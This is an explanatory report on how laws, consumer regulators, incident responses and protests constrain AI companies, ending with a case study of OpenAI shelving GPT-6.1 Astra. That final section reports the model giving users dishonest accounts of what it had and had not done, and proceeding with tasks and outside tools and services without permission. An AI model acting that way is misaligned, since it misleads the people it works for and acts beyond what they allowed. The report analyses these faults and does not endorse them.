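SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a policy for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They may not make materially false statements about those risks or whether they are following the policy. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers, which makes problems easier to detect. Only the state's attorney general can seek fines under the law.

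An early accusation shows how hard it can be to establish a breach. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies, claimed that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The group said that OpenAI's policy therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that these were missing. OpenAI replied that the policy required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating. A law that holds companies to their own policies gives them a reason to write those policies vaguely, much as the experiments on hypocrisy suggested.

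SB 53 also allows a company to weaken its policy if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic openly replaced its promise to pause, which the law permits. If Anthropic had left the old policy on its website and quietly ignored it, California could have fined it. The law therefore protects the public against secret breaches of a pledge but does little to stop a company from withdrawing one.

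New York's legislature originally passed a stricter bill, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. It would also have barred companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to lower the fines, drop the ban and bring the text close to California's. The state cannot punish anyone under the act until 2027.

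The EU's law is harder for a company to escape by revising its own policy, because the duties to assess and reduce serious risks are in the law itself. Most leading laboratories have signed a code of practice that explains how to comply, though Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The code still lets each company decide what level of risk is acceptable, but the European Commission can challenge that decision. The Commission can also demand documents, order a company to reduce a risk, and withdraw a model from the European market. It has been able to fine the makers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and EU investigations of large technology companies usually take more than a year.

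The fines would probably differ greatly in their effect. For a company with $30 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine equals less than 18 minutes' revenue, while the European maximum would be $900 million, or about 11 days' revenue. In the earlier example, a laboratory could gain $300 million by skipping tests. With a 20% chance of being caught, even the full European fine would cost it only $180 million on average. With a 50% chance, the average cost would be $450 million, enough to make the tests worthwhile without any help from customers.

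A broken promise can also violate consumer law. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that misleads reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, and it has already done so over exaggerated claims about AI. DoNotPay, which advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", agreed in 2024 to pay $193,000 after the FTC said the company had never tested whether its product performed as well as a human lawyer. A laboratory that falsely claimed to have run a safety test could face a similar case.

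A sincere promise that a company later withdraws is harder to attack, because it was true when the company made it, but the FTC has sometimes acted anyway. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold reading lessons, of collecting customers' data under a promise not to share it, then changing its privacy policy and renting out the data it already had. Those customers had handed over their data in reliance on the promise, but few chatbot subscribers could show that they subscribed because the chatbot's maker had promised to pause development.

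The FTC also has to show that the promise mattered to consumers. It can presume that an explicit claim did, but the company can rebut this with evidence, and most Americans have no opinion of Anthropic. The public indifference that protects a laboratory's reputation could therefore also help it in court. The FTC can seldom fine a company for a first deception. It usually obtains an order and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook settled with the FTC in 2012 and was fined $5 billion in 2019 for breaking the resulting order.

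### How often companies change course

AI companies rarely respond formally when their products cause harm. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mainly from news reports. The database's editors had marked 48 of the incidents as having drawn a response, in 163 reports. The researchers found that only five of those reports were official statements in which a company openly acknowledged what had happened. Most of the others quoted victims, campaigners or politicians, or recorded a spokesperson's reply to a journalist.

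In the five statements, companies promised improvement but did not explain what they would do differently. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release in 2016. The count is certainly too low, since volunteers began marking responses only in 2023 and companies often fix a product without announcing it. It also measures whether a company admitted something, not whether it changed its conduct.

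Companies were not more likely to respond when they were easy to identify. The same organisation had built and operated the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those that drew a response. Richards and colleagues also suggest that companies respond more seriously to organisations than to individuals. Microsoft opened an investigation within a month when its AI harmed another organisation, whereas users harmed by Tay got a blog post. Those incidents were about seven years apart, so they are weak evidence for a general rule.

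The 43 disputes that Pi and colleagues studied had better results, because in each of them somebody had made a specific demand.

| Main outcome | Disputes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation abandoned the system or project | 16 | Project Maven; the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020 |
| It made some other change or paid compensation | 14 | Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for under-18s; Anthropic's payment to authors |
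| It did nothing, or made only a gesture | 6 | The 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development; a hunger strike against Anthropic |
| No result yet | 7 | Project Nimbus |

Protesters obtained something in 30 of the 43 disputes, but this is not a general success rate, because the researchers chose the cases for variety and one of their main sources was a study of algorithms that organisations had already abandoned. Many of the targets were public bodies, which have to answer to voters and courts. Companies account for seven of the 16 abandonments, and regulators helped apply pressure in three of those seven, including the Cruise case.

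Who protested seems to have mattered less than one might expect. Staff, unions or professional groups took part in 14 disputes, 11 of which led to some change. Regulators took part in 12, nine of which led to some change. Both rates are close to the 70% for all disputes, and there are too few cases to rank the groups.

Pi and colleagues put more weight on the circumstances. Organisations gave way fastest when the harm had already happened, its cause was obvious and they had an alternative that was easy to adopt. The British government, for instance, could replace its grading algorithm with teachers' own assessments within days. Protesters did badly when they warned of future harm or threatened an organisation's main business. The campaign to pause AI development did both. Five of the disputes were about how AI laboratories develop or train their general-purpose models, and of these only the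 writers' copyright claim against Anthropic produced a change. That claim concerned copying that had already happened, and a court could order the company to pay.

Even a legal victory may change little unless somebody enforces it. European authorities fined the facial-recognition company Clearview AI a total of €95.7 million, but it has largely avoided paying because it has no office or assets in the EU. The leading American laboratories would find it much harder to avoid paying because they have European offices and paying customers. Idaho agreed in 2017 to replace a tool that set disabled people's care budgets, but it still had not done so in 2025, when a court found the state in contempt.

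### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI dropped a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, for safety reasons. It had planned to release the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new model over safety. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help.

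Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had become less honest with users about what it had and had not done. Jain said it had also become worse about going ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

OpenAI said the model fell short of the company's own standards, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The company had a motive to present the decision as a matter of principle, but it doesn't seem to have planned the episode as publicity, because it confirmed the decision only after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported it. The concerns came from researchers who had tested the model, so the company at least had a testing process that could stop a release.

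Concern for its reputation could have led OpenAI to the same decision. An assistant that lies about its work or uses accounts without permission harms the paying customer, and companies lose business over that kind of harm. A business that found Astra deleting files without asking would have had good reason to try Claude or Gemini. Altman had also just called publicly for slower development, so releasing a less honest model a few weeks later would have looked hypocritical.

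The direct evidence for staff pressure is weaker. The July letter and Coxon's resignation came before the decision and may have made managers more receptive to bad test results. But the letter was about the pace of AI development in general, and Coxon worked for a different company. Robinson's departure became public only around the time of the decision or shortly after it.

The law gave OpenAI further reasons for caution. California could have fined it for breaking its published policy, and the EU had gained the power to impose much larger fines eight weeks earlier. In October 2025, OpenAI had also made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware in return for their consent to its conversion into a more conventional company, including keeping a board committee with the power to halt a release. Jain mentioned none of this to Zeff, and neither of the faults she described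 clearly broke a specific rule. The legal duties probably mattered more as background, because internal records of failed tests could become evidence against a company if it released the model and harm followed.

OpenAI also gave up fairly little by shelving the model. Gangwar (2026) noted in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before the decision. Customers already had a new model to use, and OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Pi and colleagues found that organisations give way most easily when the fault is clear and an alternative is available, as was the case here.

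OpenAI most likely applied its own standards to faults that would have annoyed its customers, at a time when waiting did it little harm. Staff and regulators may have made the decision easier. In November the company said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter safety requirements were slowing its releases, so it may be willing to accept such delays again. The choice would be harder if a model served its customers perfectly but made it easier for someone else to build a weapon, especially if a rival had just taken the lead.
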